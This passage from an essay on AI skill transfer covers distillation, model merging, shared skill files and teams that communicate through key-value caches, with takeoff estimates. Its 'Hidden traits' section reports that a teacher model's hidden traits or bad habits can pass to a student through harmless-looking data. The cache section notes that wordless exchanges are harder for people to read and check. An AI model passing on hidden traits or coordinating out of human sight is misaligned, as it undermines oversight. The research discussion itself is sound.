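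If the firms would never agree to joint training, it doesn't matter that a merged model is worse than a jointly trained one. The company has to decide whether one merged model is more useful than two separate specialists, and the Llama results suggest that this depends on how much specialist skill its customers need. If the two firms' models have different starting points, or if the company can't get their weights, it has to transfer the skill by imitation instead.

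## Distillation: teaching one model's skill to another

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Training requires only the teacher's outputs, so the two models can differ in size, design and starting weights. If the payroll firm refuses to share its model but lets the AI company query it, the AI company can train a student on the answers.

In the simplest method, a developer trains the student model on the teacher's answers as ordinary text. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can also use the probabilities it gives, at each point in a text, to every token in its vocabulary as the next token. For example, after "The refund reduces", the teacher might give 70% to "sales", 25% to "revenue" and 5% to everything else. The finished text contains only one of these words, but the probabilities also show that the other was a reasonable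 choice.

Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the student gives the three options 40%, 40% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.20. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly.

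Storing the teacher's probabilities takes a lot of space. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) calculated that a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens requires 129 kilobytes for each token of text, or about 260 petabytes for a dataset of 2 trillion tokens. When they kept only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each point, the student's loss rose by 0.11, but nearly all of this increase disappeared when the student also learned from the actual text. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, describes keeping the 32 most likely tokens and grouping the rest into one category.

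### Scoring the student's own writing

A student that learns from the teacher's texts practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has seen no examples of how to recover, so it makes more mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, also warns that the student may pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

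In on-policy distillation, the student does the writing and the teacher scores every token. One round has four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the program records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
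4. The program adjusts the student's weights to make high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring tokens less likely.

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3. Averaged over the student's writing, these scores measure the KL divergence with the two models' roles swapped, so the student is penalized most for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. The teacher can score an answer in one pass, while the smaller, cheaper model does the slow work of writing it.

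Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave low scores to the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning, but it didn't penalise the final answer, which followed naturally from the preceding text.

Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single reward based on the wrong answer, without showing where the reasoning failed. A teacher scores every token, so a 5,000-token answer gets 5,000 scores instead of one reward. Many of those scores are close to zero and teach the student little, so the actual saving has to be measured in experiments.

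### Measured savings

The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a small model that initially scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

Thinking Machines Lab set out to replicate this result. It first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, which raised its score to 60%. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 more prompts then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by training on more answers would have taken about 2 million prompts. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the compute if the answers already existed, and a thirtieth if a teacher model had to generate them.

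The 2 million figure is an extrapolation, because nobody ran the longer training. The comparison also starts after the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Including the student's training on those prompts would reduce the saving from ninefold to between threefold and fourfold.

A second experiment is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same model and skill throughout. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation could also use shorter texts and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less compute overall than reinforcement learning.

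This figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. If that takes 1 unit of compute and each distillation takes 0.02, the first student takes 1.02 units in total, slightly more than reinforcement learning alone. Ten students take 1.2 units, compared with 10 if each were trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute searching for a strategy that works, and distillation saves the later students from repeating that search.

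The same is true of experience. In another test, the student trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics problem and roughly matched the teacher on the AIME. This sample efficiency looks extraordinary only if the teacher's experience is left out. The teacher had already practised on many problems, and its scores for the student's answers carried the results of that practice.

### Combining specialists

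A student can have several teachers. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which the phone maker Xiaomi uses for its MiMo models. The developer trains several copies of one model by reinforcement learning, each in a different subject, and these specialists become the teachers. The student is another copy of the original model, and each of its answers goes to the teacher for the relevant subject.

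Ma and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, following instructions and software engineering, and measured how much of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each method closed. Multi-teacher distillation closed 94% on average. Joint reinforcement learning on all three subjects closed 88%, the better of two ways of merging the specialists' weights closed 86%, and training on the specialists' texts closed 82%.

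Xiaomi also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The table combines results from Ma and colleagues with those in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
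| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Using tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Finding facts online (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

On most of these tests, the combined model is about as good as the specialist. The exception is BrowseComp, where it gained less than a third of the specialist's advantage, despite the technical report's claim that the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains." Where the combined model outscored the specialists, distillation may not be the only cause, because by default Xiaomi adds ordinary rewards for correct answers to the teachers' scores during training.

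Ma and colleagues call the method more sample-efficient. In the Qwen3 test, the student matched its teachers in following instructions and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per subject, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 samples. With those included, multi-teacher distillation used more samples than joint training, though it produced a better model. As with Cohere's merging, teams can train the specialists separately, so they don't have to restart every subject when a run fails in one.

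The number of teachers can grow without increasing the compute needed for scoring. Upstage's Solar Open 2 has twelve teachers, but only one scores each answer, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports more than ten for DeepSeek-V4, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports more than ten for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Averaging the weights of twelve specialists would dilute what each had learned, whereas a distilled student can imitate one specialist's full behaviour on each prompt. The student still has to practise every subject and fit all the skills into one set of weights.

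Developers can also repeat the cycle. Starting from the combined model, Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled them back into it. This raised the share of the original gap that the combined model closed from 94% to 99%. The improvement came from new reinforcement learning in the second round, which distillation then passed on to the combined model.

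### When distillation saves compute

Developers can also use distillation in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied this with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. For ordinary training, they found that a model with N parameters trained on D tokens reaches a loss of about

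L = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

For distillation, they fitted a second formula:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Symbols without a subscript S or T are fitted constants. The terms after the plus sign describe how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher. This shortfall shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, but grows as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

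The compute for a distillation has three parts:

3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T

F(N) is the compute a model with N parameters uses to read one token, roughly 2N FLOP. The first part is the compute for training the student on D_S tokens, the second is for calculating the teacher's probabilities for those tokens, and the third is for training the teacher on D_T tokens.

For a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the formulas predict a loss of 2.37 from ordinary training and 2.32 from distillation with a teacher whose loss is 2.20. To reach 2.32 by ordinary training, the student would need 36 billion tokens. A teacher with a loss of 2.20 could be a model with 2.4 billion parameters trained on 48 billion tokens.

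| What the developer pays for | FLOP | Share of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training to a loss of 2.32 | 2.2e20 | 100% |
| Distillation: student's training only | 1.2e20 | 56% |
| Student's training and teacher's probabilities | 2.2e20 | 100% |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 9.1e20 | 420% |

Distillation takes 44% less compute than ordinary training if somebody else has already trained the teacher and stored its probabilities. It saves nothing if the developer has to run the teacher, and takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training if the developer also has to train it. The percentages are rough, because Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact formula for F. A smaller teacher trained for longer, with 1.5 billion parameters and 87 billion tokens, would be just as good but take less compute to run, and the figure in the third row would fall to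 83% of ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues recommend such teachers when the compute needed to run them matters.

If the developer stores the probabilities and reuses them for several students, the whole project becomes cheaper than ordinary training once there are nine students. A company that wanted nine identical students would train one and copy it, so this saving matters only when the students have to differ, as in a family of models of different sizes.

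In general, distillation uses compute more efficiently than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, so that it isn't trained for just one student. Even then, the advantage lasts only up to a certain amount of student training, which is larger for bigger students. Given enough text and compute, ordinary training always catches up, because both methods search for good weights in the same network.

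Busbridge and colleagues also report that distillation took about three quarters as much compute as ordinary training for a student with 500 million parameters, and about half as much for one with 10 billion. They say these figures include the teacher's training. This is probably a slip, since they find elsewhere that distillation never saves compute when the teacher's training is counted.

A twofold saving is small compared with the 50- to 100-fold saving that Thinking Machines Lab measured. A likely reason is that ordinary pretraining already gives feedback on every token, since the text contains the next one, and the teacher's probabilities only make that feedback more informative. In reinforcement learning, they replace a single reward for a whole attempt with feedback on every token.

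Companies often have a suitable teacher anyway, because they have trained a large model to sell. Distilling it into a smaller model also reduces the compute needed for each later use, so Epoch AI lists distillation among the ways to trade training compute for inference compute.

### Better teachers and worse students

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher lowered the student's loss only up to a point, after which the loss rose again. The stronger teacher's predictions were harder for the student to imitate.

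Ma and colleagues saw a worse failure when they replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen3 model that was better at mathematics. With the original specialist as teacher, the student's score on the 2026 AIME had risen from 54.5% to 65.3%. With the larger teacher, it fell to 51.6%, and to 0.4% in a version of the method that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The student's probabilities initially differed from the larger teacher's by about five times as much as from the original specialist's, so the student mostly received low scores and little guidance on how to improve.

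*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The student and teacher should have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher should have abilities that the student didn't encounter in its own training, not just a higher test score.

Distillation can also damage skills the student already had. MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though its teacher for that skill was an earlier version of itself. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in the later MiMo-V2.5, which used a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers to stop the student from drifting. The creative writing result suggests that such a safeguard reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

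Distillation from an earlier version of a model can also restore skills that other training has weakened. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, mixed with general conversations. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher, with general prompts unrelated to the documents. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

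An AI company could use the same method after training a model on a client's records. The company would have to keep the old version and run an extra round of distillation after each update, but the model could learn the client's practices and keep most of its general skills.

### Hidden traits

A student can also learn things from its teacher that nobody wanted to pass on. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student will inherit its teacher's biases even if the text it trains on is unbiased. Experiments on "subliminal learning" by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggest that checking the teacher's outputs may not be enough to prevent unwanted learning.

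*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the numbers, which don't mention cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in a small Gemma model.

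Cloud and colleagues observed the effect when teacher and student had the same starting model. This is a concern for multi-teacher distillation, where a common starting model makes training stable. If a specialist picked up a bad habit during reinforcement learning, it might pass the habit on to the student through answers that look harmless.

It is uncertain how far the danger extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that stores a fine-tune in a small adapter. If that is right, students trained by updating all their weights may be much less vulnerable. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so it can't establish what caused the effect in the GPT models.

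### Moving skills to a new design

Distillation can move a skill to a model with a different design, unlike copying and merging, which need the two models' weights to correspond. This works because a text means the same thing whichever network produced it. Distillation that compares the two models' probabilities is more restrictive, since both models need the same tokens or some way of converting between them.

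Some results show skills transferring between quite different models. DeepSeek-R1 is a very large model that uses only some of its weights for each token, while the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters use all of theirs. After training on 800,000 prompts with answers from DeepSeek-R1, the two Qwen models scored 55.5% and 69.7% on the 2024 AIME, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Both designs are transformers, so this is weaker evidence that skills would transfer to an entirely new kind of network.

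The failure with the larger Qwen3 teacher suggests that on-policy distillation is harder to use when the teacher and student have different designs. A developer can first train the student on the teacher's texts. Once the student is reasonably likely to write the kinds of things the teacher writes, the teacher's scores on the student's own answers become more useful. Thinking Machines Lab followed this order in its replication.

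Companies can use the same approach to carry skills from one generation of models to the next. Xiaomi began the later training of MiMo-V2-Flash with millions of examples answered by its own specialised models. The new model could learn from their answers without repeating their reinforcement learning.

The new generation still needs pretraining, though. Thinking Machines Lab considers pretraining very difficult to distil because it involves so much information, and Busbridge and colleagues found that distilling it saved at most about a factor of two. Takeoff models that assume each new generation must be retrained from scratch therefore overstate the resources needed for the skills it learns after pretraining more than those needed for pretraining itself.

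Distillation also takes a training run every time, which is a lot of work for something as small as one client's refund rule. The AI company could instead write the rule down and put it in the context of every instance that needs it.

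## Sharing through notes, skill files and internal states

Once one instance has worked out how a client records refunds, it can write the procedure in a file for other instances to read before they start on that client's accounts. This doesn't require changing the weights. The company can correct the file in a minute and keep using it after replacing the model, because the new model can read it too.

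Developers now package such notes as "skills", which are folders containing written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. An instance first sees only each skill's name and one-line description, and opens the full instructions if a task seems to need them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about 2 million skills on GitHub, in online marketplaces and in partners' collections.

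### How much a good file helps

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without relevant skills that people had selected. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4 and 26 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (42.0% to 70.8%) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (45.7% to 55.4%), probably because the models' training had covered less of the specialised scientific procedure.

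Compact and standard-length skill files added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills made results worse, for example by prescribing an elaborate method when the model would have succeeded with a simpler one.

The average gain is probably higher than a company would see in practice. Reviewers rejected proposed tasks where skills made no measurable difference, and the skills in the test scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality, against an average of 6.2 for skills in general. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that almost all the evidence comes from agents that start fresh with a hand-picked skill. It proposes a test in which agents choose from whatever skills are installed, but has no results yet.

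### Notes from pooled experience

In those tests people chose the skills, but in *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) AI agents built up a shared library from their own work. For six days, eight simulated users gave their agents tasks such as summarising messages or searching for papers. Each night, another agent read the records of all eight, looked for repeated failures and proposed new or rewritten skills. The system then ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day and shared the new version only if it did better.

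| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain | Gain that followed a new or rewritten skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | 8.0 | 0 |

The last column comes from comparing the scores with the nightly logs. The safety score stayed at 24% while the system adopted new skills three nights in a row. It rose to 32% only after a night when the system retested its existing skills and got a higher result. Each reported score is the best result so far, so a lucky retest can look like progress.

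The gains in social and creative tasks are more convincing, and each followed a single change. For creative work, the change was a skill for checking that input files and folders were in place before starting. But the experiment had no comparison group in which each user's agent kept its own notes, so it doesn't show how much pooling added. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the nightly tests used extra tokens, but don't say how many.

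A shared library also needs some control over what goes into it. *SkillsVote* (2026) warns that poorly written or weakly related skills can make agents worse, and proposes checking whether a success came from the skill or from something else, such as the agent's own exploration. In *SkillCommit*, He and Yang (2026) keep each lesson tied to the case it came from until a replay shows it works on other cases. They also found that skills learned with one model helped models of other sizes and families, which isn't possible with weight changes.

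### Paying to read the file

An instance has to process a skill file every time it opens one, whereas a skill in the weights takes no extra tokens to use. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long. If 10,000 AI accountants each open a file of that length fifty times a day, together they process 600 million extra tokens a day.

Suppose the company could train the same procedure into the weights using 10 million tokens of examples. If training takes three times as much compute per token as reading, this would take as much compute as reading the file 25,000 times. Working around the clock, the 10,000 accountants would read it that many times in a little over an hour, but if only the fifty accountants at one firm needed the procedure, they would take ten days. A file keeps T low but adds to R in the formula T/N + R, so it is a good way to share knowledge that few instances use or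 that changes often.

### The line of saxophone students

Patel doubts that notes can replace learning on the job. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on continual learning, he imagines a beginner who tries the saxophone once and writes notes for the next beginner, who reads them, tries once and adds more. Patel argues that however many students did this, their notes would never let the next one play well at the first attempt. He says somebody eventually has to "accumulate the experience into the brain". He thinks the same is true of many skills that AIs will need at work.

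He is surely right about the saxophone, but a language model reading a skill file is often more like an experienced saxophonist who needs to know which key the band is playing in than a beginner. In a smaller test, Ma and colleagues gave agents three requests before and after one round of rewriting the skills. The score for saving a report rose from 28% to 100%, because the agent had been missing details of the procedure, such as where to save the file. The score for working out deadlines rose only from 41% to 48%. Ma and colleagues think this task depends more on nuanced reasoning, which a written procedure improves less.

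Skill files can also contain programs. One instance can write a script that reconciles two sets of accounts, and another can run it without knowing how to do the job itself. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks where skills helped most and found that ready-made scripts with well-chosen settings were a recurring feature.

A note is therefore enough when the reader lacks a fact, a step or a tool that it could use straight away, but not when success depends on many small judgements that nobody can put into words. AlphaGo Zero learned from 5 million games which positions tend to win. Someone could write down a few principles from those games, but a program that only read them probably wouldn't play nearly as well.

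Li and colleagues had models write their own skills, which fresh instances then used. In all three combinations tested, the pass rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. The instructions told the writer not to solve the task, so it had little experience to pass on. The result therefore doesn't test Patel's argument, though it appears to support it.

The six-day experiment is a better test because its notes came from real attempts. Scores for social and creative tasks rose after the first night and then stopped rising, although the system kept proposing changes. Patel would expect this, but six days and eight users are too few to show where the limit is.

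Training can also combine practice with notes. *SkillMaster* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model both to do tasks and to maintain its own library of skills. In simulated household chores and online shopping, this worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning and than skill libraries that the model didn't manage itself.

### Handing over what a copy has read

Instances with the same weights can avoid some of the rereading. As a transformer reads each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the key-value (KV) cache, and the model uses them to process later tokens. If a second copy loads the first copy's cache, it can continue as if it had read the text itself, because its weights use those numbers in the same way.

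A server can therefore process a skill file once and reuse the cache for every instance, provided the same text comes before the file in each context. Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of cache per token, so the cache for a 1,200-token file takes up 384 megabytes. This is about 80,000 times the size of the text, but as with Hinton's gradients, the extra size adds no information.

A cache can still be a compact way to pass on the effect of reading something. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache and kept only the question's part. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% without the examples and 63.4% with the full cache. The question's part preserved about four fifths of the benefit and took up no more space than if the model had read the question alone.

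In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built whole teams that communicate through caches and need no training to do so. In one design, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three write no text. Normally a model turns the numbers from its last layer into a word and then reads that word as its next input. These three instead apply a simple conversion to the numbers and feed them back in, for up to 80 steps. Each then passes its cache to the next copy, and the solver writes the answer.

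The table shows the percentage of correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model working alone, in a team that communicates by text, and in a team that passes caches.

| Test | One copy | Text team | Cache team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, easy (ARC-Easy) | 95.6 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| Science, harder (ARC-Challenge) | 91.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
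| Coding (MBPP+) | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 74.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 46.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Difficult science (GPQA Diamond) | 39.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| Average | 66.3 | 73.4 | 74.8 |

Working as a team added about 7 points, while passing caches instead of text added just over 1. Some of the differences are tiny; 3.3 points on the AIME, for example, is one question out of thirty. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, one step of this model's wordless reasoning can express as much as 377 tokens of text, but that extra capacity made little difference to the answers.

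The savings in tokens and time were much larger. Across the models and tests, cache teams produced 71% fewer output tokens than text teams in the four-role design and 84% fewer in a second design, where three specialists reported to a summariser. They were also about four times as fast as text teams. But text teams are slow, and the 8-billion-parameter cache team still took longer than a single copy on eight of the nine tests.

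### Can different models take part?

A model can't directly use a cache from an unrelated model. Fu and colleagues trained a converter that translates the first model's cache and adds it to the second model's own. The converter had 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiving model, a Qwen3 with about 600 million. They trained the converter on 500,000 examples.

With three partners, the receiving model was 10 to 12 points more accurate than when it worked alone, and 3 to 5 points more accurate than when the partner sent it text. Replies also came faster, by a factor of 3.5 when the partner was a small Qwen2.5 model.

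Much of that gain in accuracy didn't come from the partner's knowledge. The next table gives averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions, with the same Qwen2.5 model as the partner.

| Receiving model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| Alone, after fine-tuning on the converter's training data | 41.5% |
| With text from the partner | 42.6% |
| With a converted cache from a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
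| With a converted cache from the partner | 48.0% |

Fine-tuning alone gave almost as much benefit as the partner's text, so comparing a trained converter with an untrained exchange of text isn't quite fair. A second copy of the same model added another 5 points, even though it had received the same question and had no additional knowledge. Fu and colleagues think the benefit resembles that of letting a model process a question more than once. Replacing the copy with a different model added only 1.5 points.

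Different models can share internal states, but unlike sharing a skill file, this requires a converter and more training for each new partner. Fu and colleagues found that a much weaker partner can also mislead a stronger one.

### Is better coordination worth a factor of 3 to 10?

Davidson and Houlden had this kind of exchange in mind when they guessed, in Forethought's list of gains beyond the brain, that better coordination might bring a 3- to 10-fold gain. Their guess, which predates both cache experiments, is about how much more large teams could achieve with the same training compute. The cache teams were four times as fast and used between a third and a sixth as many output tokens. Some of these results happen to fall in the same range, but they are savings in the time and tokens needed to run a team.

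The accuracy gains reported by Zou and colleagues can be roughly converted into training compute. On six of the nine tests, teams that communicated in text averaged 81.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 85.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Passing caches instead raised the smaller model's team to 83.1%, about 40% of the way to the larger model's score. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about twice as much training compute, so passing caches was equivalent to multiplying the smaller model's training compute by about 1.3. The same calculation for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models gives a similar figure.

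A factor of 1.3 is well below 3, but it doesn't refute the guess. The teams had only four members, and each test question was short enough for one copy to attempt alone. A thousand researchers working on one project for months have far more to coordinate, so they might gain much more from better communication. The models also had no practice in communicating this way. However, errors are harder to find in a cache than in a text message, which people can read and correct.

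None of these experiments measures the quantity Davidson and Houlden were guessing at. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same long project to two large teams, one using text and the other using caches, and measuring how much more training compute the text team's model would need for the two teams to do equally well. Without such a test, the range of 3 to 10 remains a guess, though there is weak evidence that the gain is smaller for small teams on short tasks.

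A team's performance can improve a lot without its members learning anything. The cache team answered 75% of the medical questions correctly, but its weights didn't change. Once the system deletes the caches, a single copy would probably still answer 53% correctly, and the team would have to do just as much work on the next question. To keep anything the team had worked out, the company would have to save it as a note or train it into the weights.

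## Learning efficiency or deployment advantage: how to count the saving

A company that trains one AI accountant with 1e28 FLOP and copies it a million times uses a hundredth as much computation as a million people who each learn accountancy. But if the company needs only one accountant, it uses 10,000 times as much as one person. The AI is therefore a much more efficient learner than a person if we divide its training compute by the number of copies, and a much less efficient one if we don't.

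### The case for learning efficiency

Davidson and Houlden put ASARA four orders of magnitude behind the brain by comparing one training run with one human lifetime. Someone who regards copying as part of learning can object that this compares the computation needed to train a million AI workers with the computation needed to train one person. Human societies have to train each new accountant separately, while an AI company can train a model once and copy it. If learning efficiency means the number of skilled workers a given amount of computation produces, ASARA with a million copies is two orders of magnitude ahead of the brain.

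A system that can copy its results also has less need to learn with few resources. Every brain has to learn for itself within a few decades, so evolution favoured brains that learn a lot from little experience. Epoch AI points out that an AI company, by contrast, can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person, because so many copies will use the result. It seems unfair to call the company's method inefficient just because it would be a bad way to produce a single worker.

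Pooling strengthens the case. In Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, Davidson notes that no human has ten years' experience with a brand-new technique. AI could read everything written about it and practise it in parallel across thousands of copies. Even a person who learned perfectly from every hour of practice would need ten years to get the same amount of practice.

People also spend much of their lives learning things that other people already know. If each AI model in a series passed its skills directly to the next, the series could spend more of its learning on things nobody knows yet, so its knowledge might grow faster even if each lesson took more computation. Epoch AI and Davidson make parts of this argument for other purposes, but neither calls copying a form of learning efficiency.

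### The case for a deployment advantage

Copying a model changes neither its capability nor the compute used to train it, so copying can't change training efficiency. A company that needs a new capability won't get it by making more copies of its current model.

Davidson and Houlden measure headroom from ASARA onwards, so it excludes any advantage that ASARA already has. Exact copying is one such advantage, since GPT-2's weights could be copied in 2019 as exactly as any model's can today. Copying also costs almost nothing compared with training, so there is very little left to improve. This argument covers only exact copying. Merging still loses part of each skill, and companies have barely begun to learn from deployed copies, so both could get a lot better.

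The case for learning efficiency also has a problem with how it counts learners. A million instances with the same weights are either one learner or a million. If they are one learner, it needed 10,000 times as much computation as a person. If they are a million, 999,999 of them received the skill without learning it. Either way, the training compute divided by a million is not the amount that any of them used to learn the skill.

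For estimating headroom, exact copying should be counted as a deployment advantage, not as learning efficiency. The cost per worker still helps a company decide whether to pay for a training run, and an employer decide whether to hire people or use AI. But even a millionfold drop in that cost doesn't indicate how much better the next training run could be.

### Where the copies already are

Copies play a large role in the forecast, although the list of possible gains beyond the brain has no row for them. The forecast assumes from the start that 30 fast systems replace each human researcher. Davidson and Houlden justify that number by supposing that the company's chips could run a million human-equivalents. With 1,000 human researchers to replace, that gives 1,000 human-equivalents per researcher, or roughly 30 systems running at 30 times human speed.

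This workforce couldn't exist without copying. The same chips need nearly four months to perform the 1e28 FLOP of one training run, so a company that had to train every AI researcher separately would produce about three a year.

The number of copies then affects the speed of research. In the simple growth model that Davidson and Houlden use, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. After also looking at surveys and other estimates, they settle on a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

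They also measure software in copies. Software "doubles" when the same compute can run twice as many copies in parallel, or when another improvement is equally useful. They estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software, because the company can use the gain to train a more capable model. At that rate, a tenfold gain in training efficiency is as useful as running 100 times as many copies. The estimate is rough, since toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity about 2.5. Across that range, the tenfold gain would be as useful as running about 50 to 300 times as many copies.

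Finally, the OOMs of headroom lead to more copies. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about the effect of a million-fold (six-OOM) increase in effective compute. The company could go from 30,000 AI researchers to 30 million, a 1,000-fold increase in copies, with each copy thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A forecaster who added a further allowance for having so many copies would count part of those six OOMs twice.

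*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a toy model in which research output grows only because more copies of an AI can run on the same chips. No copy gets better at writing papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of running AIs, so the company can run two researchers on the same hardware, and later four. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

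### Ten times the copies, or one more OOM of headroom

The exponent of 0.3 measures the returns to parallel labour. Davidson and Houlden get it by multiplying 0.6 by 0.5. They use 0.6 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and 0.5 because they attribute half of software progress to researchers' thinking and half to compute for experiments, which stays fixed. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6 and let the product range from 0.15 to 0.6.

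If a company suddenly had ten times as many copies working on software, progress would speed up by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. At the ends of the exponent's range, the factor would be 1.4 or 4. In the model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast but doesn't change the limit.

The boost is smaller when the extra copies come from better software, because further improvements are then harder to find. With fixed compute and the median values, the speed of progress is proportional to

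L^0.3 × S^(−0.25)

where L is the amount of research labour and S is the level of software. If software improves tenfold and the company can therefore run ten times as many researchers, the extra labour doubles the speed, but the added difficulty multiplies it by 0.56. Progress ends up only about 12% faster.

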